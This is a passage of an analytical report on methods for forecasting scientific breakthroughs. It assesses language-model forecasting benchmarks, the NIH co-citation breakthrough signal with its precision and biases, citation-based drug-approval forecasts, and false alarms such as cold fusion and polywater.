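The main test also mixed data from different years when splitting pairs into training and test sets. The four-field test is fairer because its model was trained on earlier years and tested on outcomes in 2022 and 2023.

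#### Precursors of breakthroughs

Maillart and colleagues forecast new links between concepts, which they describe as only the "structural precursors" of breakthroughs. They haven't yet tested whether the predicted links lead to highly cited work or to work that scores well on the disruption index.

Many of the correct forecasts may not concern new combinations. For the longest forecasts, the strongest predictor was whether the two concepts were already linked. A model can do well by predicting that existing links will last, which is useful for planning but doesn't detect anything new. The model also works only with concepts already named in OpenAlex, so it can't forecast a completely new one.

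The team checked the model's five-year forecasts against two chapters of an expert book on quantum technology. Like the experts, the model predicted closer ties between computer architecture, quantum algorithms and quantum annealing, a method of solving optimisation problems. This agreement is evidence that the model's forecasts are sensible, but not that the model was ahead of the experts.

The other forecast was that ties would strengthen between quantum technologies and "generative grammar", a linguistic theory of sentence structure. Maillart and colleagues interpret this as convergence with AI. The database's software probably mislabeled papers on generative AI. An expert could notice this because the concepts have readable names, an advantage over models that represent ideas only as strings of numbers.

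### Language models as forecasters

A language model can use what papers say as well as how they are linked. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one task, a model was given the titles and abstracts of the earlier work that had most influenced a paper, and had to write that paper's title and abstract.

Another language model rated the similarity between the forecast and the real abstract from 1 to 10. Copying out one of the influential papers at random scored 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 5.6, and a version of GPT-5 that could also search the earlier literature scored 5.9. These scores probably overstate the models' ability to forecast, because the few papers that most influenced a piece of work, three on average, reveal much of its idea.

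Some forecasts were very close. Given six papers on how language models handle unanswerable questions, the GPT-5 agent proposed finding a direction inside the model that represents whether a question has an answer. The real paper did this, and the forecast scored 9. But when Ajith and colleagues used models to generate a whole year of papers, those papers were less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period. A forecaster with this tendency would predict ordinary papers better than unusual ones.

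#### CUSP

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test called CUSP, which covers 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. The natural science events come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events from popular papers and benchmark records. The team turned these events into 17,429 questions of four kinds: whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it, how the model would achieve it, and when the result will appear.

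The table gives the results for events after each model's training data ends.

| Model | Chose the right approach | Right on whether it happens | Median error in dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 53% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 48% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 52% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 53% | 12 months late |
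| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 45% | 4 months late |

Guessing would choose the right approach 25% of the time, and every model did much better than that. GPT-5.4 also did far better than the older GPT-4o. At predicting whether an advance would happen, no model beat always answering "no", which was right 57% of the time.

The models did worse when they had to propose an approach without seeing any options. GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 out of 10 overall but only 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched what the scientists had done. Its proposals were often plausible, but there are usually many plausible ways to approach a problem.

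The yes-or-no result needs careful interpretation because the questions differ from those a funder would ask. Wu and colleagues wrote them from existing papers, then altered some claims to make them false. One true claim was that a compound strengthened the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by December 2025. This is a sensible judgement about base rates, since most precise claims about future results don't come true, but it was wrong here because a real paper had already reported the finding.

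The multiple-choice questions are easier than real forecasting because each one includes a problem that somebody is going to solve. Early detection also requires finding that problem, which is a large part of the task.

Wu and colleagues found that the models' forecasts improved when they could search web pages from before the training cut-off. Unrestricted search, which could find the answers, improved the forecasts much more. For GPT-5.4's date forecasts, searching the older pages raised the score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44.

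People did better than GPT-4o in one comparison on 100 events in AI. Given the same evidence, they were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 40%. But the events had already happened, and participants may still have known something about them despite being told to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models tested. Wu and colleagues didn't run the comparison with GPT-5.4, and all six models they tested have newer successors, so the gap between people and the best current models is unknown.

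All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, a serious error for a detector because it would lead a funder to wait. Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about future events, so that nobody could know the answers in advance. One was when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

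## The NIH signal for coming biomedical breakthroughs

The NIH's Office of Portfolio Analysis studies what the agency's research money produces. Members of the office helped build the model that predicts clinical citations, and they have also tried to predict breakthroughs directly, using a method that Davis and colleagues posted as a preprint in December 2025. Like Klavans and colleagues, they follow research clusters through time, but their method flags four or five clusters, compared with the roughly 1,500 that Klavans and colleagues flagged from one year of data.

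The office had been advertising the forecasts for some time. In the talk *Use of portfolio analysis in data-driven decision making* (Santangelo, 2022), its director told research funders that the office was predicting breakthroughs "in the next 2 to 12 years".

### A new map for every year

The team began with 17.2 million PubMed papers published up to 2017 and linked them by co-citation, according to Townson's (2026) *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, a summary on preLights, a site where researchers discuss preprints. The Ecosyste.ms listing for the team's code, *predictivebreakthroughs*, shows that the software drops links weaker than 0.35 and sorts the remaining network into topics with regularized Markov clustering.

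Markov clustering simulates a walker moving at random from paper to paper along the links. Inside a dense group of papers, most links lead back into the group, so the walker tends to stay there. The algorithm exaggerates this tendency by raising each probability to a power, called the inflation, and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the walker has a 60% chance of moving to paper A and a 40% chance of moving to paper B. The NIH team's inflation of 1.2 changes these to about 62% and 38%, while an inflation of 2 would change them to about 69% and 31%. After many rounds, the weak connections between groups fade away, leaving separate clusters. Higher inflation produces more and smaller clusters.

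This produced about 50,000 topics, averaging roughly 340 papers each. To check that the topics made sense, the team compared the wording of pairs of papers. Papers in the same topic resembled each other more than papers in the same specialist journal, such as *Blood* or *Genetics*, did.

The team then repeated the process for every year from 1981 to 2017, each time using only papers published by then. The 2008 map, for example, contains nothing from 2009, so later information can't leak into it as it does in the newer model of Klavans and colleagues. By matching each year's clusters with the next year's, the team could follow a topic as it grew, split or merged with another.

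The maps still lag behind the research, as all co-citation data do. Other scientists had already read, used and cited the "new" papers in the 1996 map by the end of that year.

### The pattern in 21 prize-winning topics

Davis and colleagues chose 21 breakthroughs that won major prizes, such as a Nobel Prize or a Lasker Award, a leading American prize for medical research. They traced each one back through the yearly maps to see what its topic looked like before the acclaim.

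Willis, a co-author, describes a burst of papers on a new and fast-changing topic, many of which quickly became influential. The method measures the share of a topic's papers that are new, the share that came from other topics, and each paper's influence relative to the norm for its field and age. If a topic of 100 papers gains 150 new ones in a year, 60% of its papers are new. Townson reports that the share of new papers was the strongest indicator. The cohesion of a topic's literature also mattered, and topics that led to breakthroughs had merged with others more often than ordinary topics.

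The team used these measures to train a logistic regression, which combines several measurements into one probability. The software then filters the most promising topics to produce the final signals.

The strongest indicator is a form of momentum, as in ARBITER and the forecasts of Klavans and colleagues. Simply listing the topics with the highest share of new papers each year might therefore do nearly as well. Neither Willis nor Townson reports a comparison with such a list.

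The team tested one alternative, the prestige of the journals that published a topic's papers. The topics that signalled a breakthrough fell between the 79th and 97th percentiles by average journal citation rate, and 135 comparison topics scored higher. An official who followed the leading journals would have had to pick the right topics out of a much longer list. But none of the signals came from topics published mainly in low-prestige journals.

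### Seventeen out of eighteen

The team applied the finished method to two periods, 1994 to 1997 and 2014 to 2017. Willis reports that it found 18 signals in the earlier period, 17 of which can be traced to a later breakthrough. Townson's summary can be read as giving 18 for both periods combined. Willis's version fits better with the reported four or five signals a year, which would give 16 to 20 over four years.

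Townson adds that two of the 18 topics have not received a major award, and that only one of these is a known false positive. The other is probably a set of questionnaires for measuring quality of life in people with HIV. Willis counts it as a breakthrough, although she and her colleagues found no significant recognition for the people who developed it.

| 1994–97 signals | Breakthroughs | Precision |
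|---|---|---|
| Willis's count | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Only topics with a major award | 16 of 18 | 89% |

Either figure is far above the 35% precision that Klavans and colleagues achieved for fast-growing clusters, even though breakthroughs are much rarer than fast growth. The implied false alarm rate is also extremely low. If the maps of the 1990s had only 20,000 topics each, one false alarm in four years is a rate of about 0.001%, roughly 800 times lower than that of the example detector in Section 1.

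However, 18 cases is a small sample. A method with a true precision of only 73% would still get at least 17 of 18 right about one time in forty.

The acknowledged false positive is the development of COX-2 inhibitors, the painkillers sold as Vioxx and Celebrex. Doctors welcomed them as effective and non-addictive, and the topic met all of the method's criteria. Five years after US regulators approved Vioxx, researchers showed that it was associated with serious heart and circulatory problems, and its manufacturer withdrew it. Celebrex is still on sale with a warning.

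Willis concedes that officials who trusted the signal might have wasted substantial resources on these drugs, but points out that officials who trusted expert opinion would have done the same. The signal comes from what scientists choose to publish and cite, so when most of them are wrong about a topic, the signal will usually be wrong too. It summarizes expert judgement across biomedicine and provides little independent check on it.

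The COX-2 verdict also depends on the reviewer. Another reviewer could count the drugs as a success because the class is still in use, and a stricter one could decide not to count the HIV questionnaires. With only 18 signals, each such decision changes the precision by almost six percentage points.

### The signals from 2014 to 2017

The later period is a better test, because most of its outcomes were unknown when the team began presenting the method. Willis says these predictions are starting to come true and gives two examples in a discussion hosted by the Good Science Project, which works on research funding policy.

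The method flagged optical coherence tomography angiography, a way of imaging blood flow in the eye with light, in data from 2016. James Fujimoto, David Huang and Eric Swanson won a Lasker Award in 2023 for optical coherence tomography, the parent technology they introduced in 1991, not for the angiography technique, as Willis says. The award honours work that was 25 years old when the signal appeared, so it is weak evidence that the signal predicted anything.

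The other example is health care by mobile phone, which was flagged in data from 2015. Willis connects it with the spread of online appointments, which became common in 2020 largely because the pandemic closed clinics. The topic became important, but research may have had little to do with the timing.

CRISPR gene editing isn't among the examples that Willis or Townson gives. It took off in 2012 and 2013, between the two test periods.

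The NIH's range is two to twelve years, so the topics flagged in 2014 should produce their breakthroughs by the end of 2026, and those flagged in 2017 by the end of 2029. Scoring all 16 to 20 topics by a fixed rule would be far more informative than citing two chosen successes. The NIH doesn't appear to have published such a score.

### Leptin and the five-year lead

Willis's most detailed example is leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Around 1950, scientists noticed a strain of laboratory mice with inherited obesity. Early experiments suggested that something in the blood controlled the animals' appetite, but nobody could identify it. In 1994, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found the gene responsible. Three prominent papers in 1995 showed that its product, leptin, was a hormone that reduces appetite and body fat.

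The method's signal came from the 1996 data. By then, many scientists had taken up the subject, and one group had shown that the level of leptin in human blood reflects the amount of body fat. Friedman and Douglas Coleman received a Lasker Award in 2010 for discovering leptin.

The signal therefore came fourteen years before the prize, but two years after the gene and one year after the hormone. Industry had noticed by 1995, when the biotechnology company Amgen paid Friedman's university $20 million for the rights. An NIH official could have learned from the 1996 map that leptin was important, but so could anyone who had read the 1995 papers.

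This is hard to reconcile with Willis's statement that the signal appears an average of five years before a transformative discovery. If, as she argues, the signal comes from scientists moving into a field after a foundational advance, it is a reaction to something specialists have already recognized.

Both statements can be true if a first advance draws scientists into a topic, their movement creates the signal, and their work produces a larger discovery about five years later. Leptin doesn't fit this sequence, because Willis treats the work of 1994 and 1995 as the breakthrough itself. Other topics flagged between 1994 and 1997 fit it to varying degrees.

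| Topic | Already known or under way | What came after the signal | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptin | Gene found in 1994, hormone shown in 1995 | Further study of the hormone | Lasker, 2010 |
| Directed evolution of enzymes | First success in 1993 | Wide use in industry | Nobel, 2018 |
| Aneurysm repair from inside the artery | First operations reported in 1991 | US approval of devices in 1999 | Jacobson Innovation Award, 2017 |
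| Human genome sequencing | Public project began in 1990 | Draft sequence in 2001 | National Medal of Science, 2008 |
| Super-resolution fluorescence microscopy | Theoretical proposal in 1994 | Working methods in 2000 and 2006 | Nobel, 2014 |

Super-resolution microscopy, which shows details too small for ordinary light microscopes, is the best evidence that the signal can precede a breakthrough, because the methods that won the Nobel Prize came years after the signal. The human genome is the clearest case of an early signal with little practical value. The signal came before the sequence, but funders did not need an alert because the US government had already committed to a project expected to cost about $3 billion.

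The five-year average may also depend on a date that nobody could have known at the time. According to Townson, the preprint's chart of four breakthroughs marks the best indicator at the year when the share of new papers peaked. Someone watching a topic in 1996 could see that the share was high but not whether it would be higher in 1997. If the average was measured from such peaks, it describes how past breakthroughs developed better than how much warning a funder would have had.

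#### Whether early recognition is rare

Davis and colleagues write that breakthroughs are rarely recognized when they first appear. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from citation data. They found that other scientists cite almost all significant research soon after publication and that real cases of delayed recognition are rare.

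The NIH method works only if Glänzel and Garfield are largely right, because a discovery that scientists ignore produces no burst of papers. Davis and colleagues' claim conflicts less with theirs if it refers to recognition by funders and prize committees, which does tend to come late.

Willis motivates the research with Karikó's failed grant applications. But a signal that depends on a crowd of scientists could not have helped her early applications, when few others were interested in mRNA. It could have alerted funders once many scientists were working on mRNA, and the NIH lists mRNA vaccines among the topics that its algorithm has traced.

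### Hand-picked examples and uncounted misses

Fitting a model to 21 examples is risky because a formula with several adjustable parameters can match the quirks of a small sample. A reader of Willis's essay asked how the team had avoided this. Willis replied that they had tested the model on two periods twenty years apart, with later data removed from each, and found that signals formed in the same way in both.

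The code supports the point about later data, since it rebuilds the network for any chosen final year. But finding the same number and shape of signals in 2014 as in 1994 shows only that the method behaves consistently, not that the later signals are right. A method could produce similar signals at a steady rate whether or not breakthroughs follow.

The team could also make many choices knowing the outcomes, including which 21 breakthroughs to study and how to filter the candidates. Willis doesn't say whether any of the 21 overlap with the 18 topics flagged between 1994 and 1997. If some do, the method would have been tested partly on topics used to train it.

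A separate difficulty is that the team decided whether each of the 18 topics had led to a breakthrough after seeing what happened to it. Over twenty-five years, a busy topic of several hundred papers may split into many descendants, and one of them is quite likely to have won an award. In a fair comparison, independent judges would assess the 18 flagged topics mixed with 18 others of similar size and growth, without knowing which were which. If they found breakthroughs in 17 of the flagged topics and 5 of the others, the signal would be impressive. If they found 12 among the others, much of the apparent precision would come from tracing breakthroughs back to topics too generously. Neither Willis nor Townson describes a test of this kind.

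Willis acknowledges that the method may not capture every breakthrough, that the concept of a breakthrough is fuzzy, and that breakthroughs are so rare that it is difficult to formally estimate accuracy. The method found its pattern in all 21 chosen examples, but it was designed around those cases, so they can't be used to measure recall.

The same definition of a breakthrough also has to apply to hits and misses. Counting the HIV questionnaires as a hit raises precision, but then every advance of similar importance that the method failed to flag must also count as a miss. The table holds Willis's 17 hits from 1994–97 fixed and varies the true number of breakthroughs.

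| Real breakthroughs per year | Total in four years | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 40 | 43% | 0.59 |
| 20 | 80 | 21% | 0.35 |

Biomedicine publishes hundreds of thousands of papers a year, so twenty advances as important as better questionnaires for one disease seems plausible. A recall of 21% could still be useful to a funder who wants a few likely successes, but an official who assumed the list was complete would miss most of the important work.

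Like Winnink and colleagues, the NIH team could easily run a partial check by taking the Nobel Prizes and Lasker Awards for work from the mid-1990s and counting how many of the key discoveries its method had flagged.

### Gaming and well-funded fields

If funders use a signal to allocate money, people have a reason to produce that signal. Willis responded that the team had designed the method to limit gaming and that the underlying mathematics makes it "quite difficult to cast enough 'votes' for yourself". She also wants humans to check the results.

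This is plausible for a single laboratory. Two papers are linked when other papers cite both, and a topic needs many such links, from many groups, to stand out. Comparing papers with others in the same field also makes it harder to gain from habits the whole field shares.

A whole field could still change the signal without anyone cheating. If the NIH announced that it would support a flagged topic, scientists in neighbouring areas would describe their next papers in that topic's terms and cite its leading work, raising both the share of new papers and the share from other topics. Willis lists modestly repackaged work among the failures of past attempts to fund transformative research. To limit this effect, an agency could fix its list of topics before announcing any money and ignore signals that appear afterwards.

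A research administrator in the same discussion also objected that a method tuned to bursts of citations favours fields with enough money and people to produce them. Work by poorer institutions may therefore never create a signal, even when it solves common problems at low cost. Willis answered that agencies must protect the larger part of their portfolio that supports ordinary science, because breakthroughs often arise when existing fields merge or split. Protecting that funding is a sensible way to limit the harm, but it doesn't remove the bias.

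The high journal citation rates of the flagged topics give the objection some support. But Townson reports that these topics ranged widely from basic to clinical research, so the method doesn't simply favour work close to patients. The preprint's charts show what share of each topic had NIH support. Comparing that share with the share in unflagged topics of the same size and age would directly test whether the signal tracks funding.

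Outsiders can read the code but need a licence from the team to use it, according to Ecosyste.ms. Santangelo (2023), in *Optimizing investments in the scientific enterprise by implementing effective data-driven decision making*, listed publicly sharing the analytics, the underlying code and all input data as one of the office's aims, and cited a patent application for the prediction method. The restrictions make it harder for independent researchers to recount the signals or try a simpler rule on the same maps.

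*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (Arabi and Hutchins, 2026), a later paper by two of the preprint's co-authors, applies related ideas to a narrower marker, using the "flocking" of scientists into topics to forecast drug approvals. The next section covers this paper.

### A randomized funding experiment

Willis doesn't propose giving all the money to flagged topics. New fields grow out of existing ones, so a funder that supported only predicted breakthroughs would starve the research from which later ones come. She proposes an experiment instead:

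1. Identify every signal from 2018 to 2023, which should give about 30 topics.
2. Choose half of them at random and support them strongly for ten years.
3. After five years and again after ten, compare the two halves to see which produced more breakthroughs, and how quickly.

She estimates the cost at $300 million a year, or about $20 million for each funded topic. The annual total is roughly half the recent annual budget of the NIH Common Fund, which pays for projects that cut across the agency's institutes. Willis adds that each topic would need a programme manager with the expertise and authority to recruit investigators, including people outside the established groups.

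The plan's main strength is that it chooses topics at random. Agencies normally fund the topics they find most promising, so nobody can tell whether a funded topic succeeded because of the money or would have succeeded anyway. Under this plan, the two halves should differ only by chance and in their funding.

However, if the method's reported precision of 94% holds without special support, about 14 of the 15 unfunded topics will succeed anyway. Funding could add one more at most, so its main possible benefit would be speed. If far fewer of the unfunded topics succeed, the signal is less reliable than it looked in the 1990s. The unfunded half would therefore test the forecasts even if the funding had no effect.

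The small number of topics also makes a benefit hard to prove. If 7 of the 15 unfunded topics produced a breakthrough, 14 of the funded ones would have to do so for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The age of the signals is also a problem. If a programme began in 2027, the signals from 2018 would be nine years old. Signals precede breakthroughs by five years on average, so many of those topics should already have had their breakthrough. Using only the newest signals would fix this but leave fewer topics to compare. The period also includes the COVID-19 pandemic, which produced many new papers, drew in scientists from other fields and generated very high citation counts. In 2020, 106 of the signals that the JRC's software found were about the pandemic, and several of the 30 topics could be too.

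Ten years is too short to rely on Nobel Prizes, so independent judges would need a definition of success fixed in advance and shouldn't know which topics were funded. The two groups could also affect each other. Scientists might leave an unfunded topic for a funded one, making the unfunded group look worse, or a funded topic might merge with an unfunded one just before the breakthrough.

All 30 topics have the signal, so the design can't show whether it identifies better topics than people do. Asking experienced programme managers to name 30 topics at the start, and publishing both lists, would allow that comparison at almost no extra cost.

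### Whether the tool still runs

The NIH built the forecasts into iSearch Analytics, a public website for exploring research and grants. In 2023 slides, Santangelo announced a public trial version for that September and described a feature for exploring topics predicted to produce breakthroughs. According to the NIH help pages, the algorithm scans more than 35 million publications, about twice as many as the preprint covers.

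The website's landing page shows a predicted breakthrough chosen to match the month's health awareness campaign. For Breast Cancer Awareness Month, according to NIH's *Interpreting predicted breakthroughs*, it featured treatments for tumours with low levels of the protein HER2, a topic "identified in a past run of the AI algorithm". An animation of the topic covers papers from 2009 to 2022, when US regulators approved the first drug for these tumours. Other featured topics include mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which alters a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. These examples explain the method well, but visitors can't use them to judge its current forecasts.

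The help pages are undated, and the NIH doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it ran the algorithm on new data in 2026. Willis has left the agency. preLights' *Can we spot scientific breakthroughs before they happen?* (2026), published in April, describes her as the founder of the newly launched Woodley Park Institute and says she hopes to add preprints to the co-citation analysis.

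## False alarms: failed drugs, cold fusion and LK-99

The NIH team acknowledges one false alarm, the COX-2 painkillers, but one case is too few to show much about how such errors arise. Arabi and Hutchins provide a larger sample in a paper published in August 2026. They forecast which research clusters would lead to an approved drug, then ran the same model on drugs that had failed.

### How the drug forecasts work

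Like the NIH team, Arabi and Hutchins made a separate map of biomedicine for each year, going back to 1980, and followed each topic from one map to the next. Their clusters typically hold several hundred to several thousand papers.

Some citations are redundant. If a new paper cites both A and B, and B also cites A, the new paper's link to A adds little because a reader could reach A through B. Clustering a "trimmed" network without these links gave clearly better forecasts than clustering the full network or two other versions of it.

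A cluster counts as a success if it contains a paper reporting a pivotal trial, a clinical trial that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated as decisive in approving a new drug. The approvals are from 2012 and 2014–2017. For three of those years, the data include only drugs from the 20 largest companies. This left 99 drugs that the researchers could trace through the yearly maps.

The model is a logistic regression with 13 features. As in the NIH method, a high share of recent papers raises a topic's score. A high share of original research lowers it, because the topics that led to approved drugs had unusually many reviews and news articles. This weakens a claim of early detection, since people write reviews and editorials about subjects they already consider important.

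The best F1 score in cross-validation was 0.84, on a sample with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful clusters.

### Ten years before approval

The model gives each cluster a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as a flag. About 80% of the 99 drugs had a flag before approval, and about 65% had one at least eight years before. The most common lead time was ten years. Arabi and Hutchins could find the start date of a pivotal phase 2 trial for 29 of the drugs. Phase 2 trials usually give the first evidence of whether a drug works in patients. The flag came before the trial started for 25 of the 29 drugs (86%).

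These lead times are long enough to be useful, but the test favours the model because the 99 drugs also supplied its training examples. As a check, Arabi and Hutchins ran it on ten best-selling drugs from outside the sample. It flagged eight before approval, and six of these, including Humira and Keytruda, at least seven years before. But they chose these drugs for their sales, so the check cannot measure how often the model raises false alarms.

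The lead time also starts from the first year a topic's score crosses the threshold, so a topic gets a new chance every year. If an ordinary cluster had a 5% chance of crossing each year, independently of other years, 54% of ordinary clusters would cross at least once in 15 years. Real scores are more stable from year to year than this assumes, so the true figure is probably much lower. Arabi and Hutchins show that randomly chosen clusters mostly score low, but they don't report how many ever crossed the threshold.

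### Thirteen failed drugs with the same signal

The most revealing test uses a list the FDA published in 2017 of 22 drugs and other products whose phase 2 and phase 3 trials disagreed. Phase 3 trials are the large studies on which approval usually depends. Arabi and Hutchins left out one drug, which the FDA had approved and which was later withdrawn, and scored the topics behind the other 21.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
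|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs | 81 | 18 | 82% |
| Failed drugs | 13 | 8 | 62% |

The flags for the 13 failed drugs came an average of seven years before the failure became known.

Arabi and Hutchins report that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.55 from Fisher's exact test. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this unlikely if approved and failed drugs had the same chance of a flag. Their counts, 81 of 99 against 13 of 21, give a p-value of about 0.08. The reported value may be a copying error. The article prints a t-value of −15.866 beside it, which Fisher's test doesn't produce, and a different test in the same article has a t-value of 15.866.

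A p-value of 0.08 still misses the usual 5% threshold, so the stated conclusion formally holds. But this p-value is much weaker evidence that the model treats the two groups alike. With only 21 failed drugs, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

The topics of approved drugs were flagged about 1.3 times as often as those of failed drugs. If a drug has a 50% chance of approval, a flag on its topic raises that chance to about 57%, which is a small gain for a company deciding which drug to develop.

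These failures were also unusually promising, since most had looked good enough in phase 2 to justify an expensive phase 3 trial. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the model separates successes from near-successes, but it doesn't test how the model treats topics that never produce a serious drug candidate.

#### A promising topic or a promising drug

Arabi and Hutchins interpret the signal as evidence that a line of research looks promising for treatment, not that a particular drug will work. Their example is iniparib, a cancer drug that failed in phase 3, although two other drugs in the same class, olaparib and niraparib, later succeeded. The signal would have been a good reason to fund research on the whole class, but not to invest in iniparib.

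Other results support this interpretation. The disease that a drug treats usually ranks high among the subject labels of its cluster, but the drug's own name usually doesn't. Still, the disease alone doesn't explain the score. Arabi and Hutchins paired 130 clusters from the drug histories with the clusters closest in size from the same year that dealt mainly with the same disease. The matches scored 0.31 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the model can distinguish between topics within a disease, but not between the drugs that a topic produces.

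This interpretation makes the forecasts hard to refute. If one drug fails, the topic may produce another ten years later, and a cluster of a thousand papers on a common disease will probably produce something eventually. A fair test would set a deadline and count how many of the 13 flagged topics had produced an approved drug by then. The article names only one class of approved drugs from those topics.

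Iniparib and the COX-2 painkillers are the false alarms that count least against a detector. The research behind them was productive, and the products failed because of problems that only large trials or wide use could reveal, so citation data from several years earlier couldn't have shown them. The companies that paid for the phase 3 trials had far more information and also judged the drugs promising.

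### How many other topics the model flags

The F1 score of 0.84 comes from a balanced sample, so it is a poor guide to precision on a real map. Arabi and Hutchins put the results for the full set of clusters in a supplement, and the article gives no precision for them.

As a rough calculation, suppose that precision and recall were both 0.84 on the balanced sample, which implies a false alarm rate of 16%. Suppose also that a year's map has 20,000 clusters and that 1% of them will lead to an approval. The model would then flag 168 of the 200 successful clusters and 3,168 of the others, so about 5% of the flagged clusters would lead to an approval. The 0.75 threshold that the researchers use for lead times is probably stricter than the one behind the F1 score, so the real precision could be higher.

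Any measured precision would also be too low, because the training data cover only a small minority of the trials that have led to approvals. Companies didn't have to register most trials before a 2007 law. A cluster behind an older drug, or one missing from the curated lists, counts as a failure even though it succeeded. Arabi and Hutchins argue that some of their "false positives" are of this type, and the results for the ten best-selling drugs support them.

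They also publish forecasts. Using data up to 2025, they list 43 clusters that scored above 0.75 in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and present the small number as a sign that the model is selective. However, they first removed all but the highest-scoring cluster for each main subject label, so the model may have flagged many more than 43. The list includes the largest cluster on the map, which covers disturbances of the body's normal bacteria. They set no date by which a drug should appear.

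### Cold fusion

In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode. Fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees, so a working version might have provided cheap energy. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and most physicists soon concluded that no fusion had occurred.

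In *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, Ackermann (2006) counted the papers on cold fusion and compared them with those on polywater. Soviet scientists reported polywater in 1962 as a new form of water, but it turned out to be water with impurities. Few people noticed it until an American group published a confirmation in *Science* in 1969.

| Cold fusion | Papers | Polywater | Papers |
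|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 246 | 1969 | 55 |
| 1990 | 320 | 1970 | 132 |
| 1991 | 177 | 1971 | 129 |
| 1992 | 96 | 1972 | 56 |
| 1993 | 96 | 1973 | 13 |
| 1994 | 65 | 1974 | 5 |

A detector based on growth would very probably have flagged cold fusion. At the end of 1990, the topic was at its peak, so it has the highest possible value on the "stage" indicator of Klavans and colleagues. Its paper vitality, which is high when most papers are new, would have been 0.78 if all the papers had formed one cluster, compared with 0.29 for a topic with steady output over ten years. Yet the number of papers fell by 70% in the next three years.

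Methods that score single papers would have had the same trouble. Between 1989 and 1991, 743 papers on cold fusion appeared, so the Utah paper probably drew more than the 52 new citing authors that the inflow rule of Winnink and colleagues requires. A paper that reports a failed replication cites the original claim, so it strengthens the signal as much as a confirmation would.

Ackermann looked for features that set such episodes apart. Four fitted both polywater and cold fusion: one or a few founding papers, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, a rapid rise and fall in the number of papers, and papers from several disciplines. In cold fusion, no field published more than about 40% of the papers. Neither case had an unusual number of authors per paper. A preference for journals that publish short reports quickly was strong only in the early years of polywater.

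None of this gives an early warning of failure. Ackermann compared the two episodes with the average of all scientific literature, not with fast-growing discoveries that held up. High-temperature superconductivity also began with a founding paper and a rush of scientists, but it became a lasting field. A drop in the number of authors and papers does distinguish failures from lasting fields, but it appears only after specialists have lost interest.

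Researchers still published 20 papers on cold fusion in 2001, often under new names such as "low energy nuclear reactions". *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of the subject, cites a paper from the field's fifteenth international conference, in Rome, and a 2023 essay arguing that academia has misjudged cold fusion for three decades. A few scientists reject the mainstream view that it was a false alarm.

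### Whether collaboration reveals a failed field

Collaboration patterns might distinguish cold fusion from a real field in its first two years, even if paper counts can't. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) tested this on seven established fields and cold fusion, linking two authors if they had ever written a paper together. A young field consists of small, separate groups. As a successful field grows, the groups join until most authors belong to a single connected network, the giant component. Cold fusion never reached this stage, despite hundreds of papers.

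An earlier version of the study, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, gives the numbers. The number of links between authors follows a simple rule:

links = A × (number of authors)^α

A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, the number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is greater than 1, each doubling of the field multiplies the links per author by 2^(α − 1), so authors have more collaborators on average. The last column below uses this formula.

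| Field | Papers | Authors | α | Change in links per author when the field doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Prions and scrapie | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
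| H5N1 bird flu | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

The explanation is plausible. Scientists can collaborate once they share concepts and techniques that work, and young researchers who move between laboratories connect the groups. Cold fusion had no experiment that worked reliably, so the groups studying it had little to share.

However, the pattern is much less useful for identifying false alarms than it appears from the table. Cold fusion is the only failed field in the table. Among the real fields, H5N1 bird flu has the closest α, at 1.05 ± 0.03, compared with 0.99 ± 0.02 for cold fusion. Bird flu was a real danger, but outbreaks had drawn people to it, rather than a new idea.

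Quantum computing is a more serious problem for the test. According to Bettencourt and Kaiser, its network grew slightly for many years without becoming denser, until the field gained a shared framework in 1994 and 1995. A funder who applied the test in 1993 would have grouped quantum computing with cold fusion, just before the advance that made it important.

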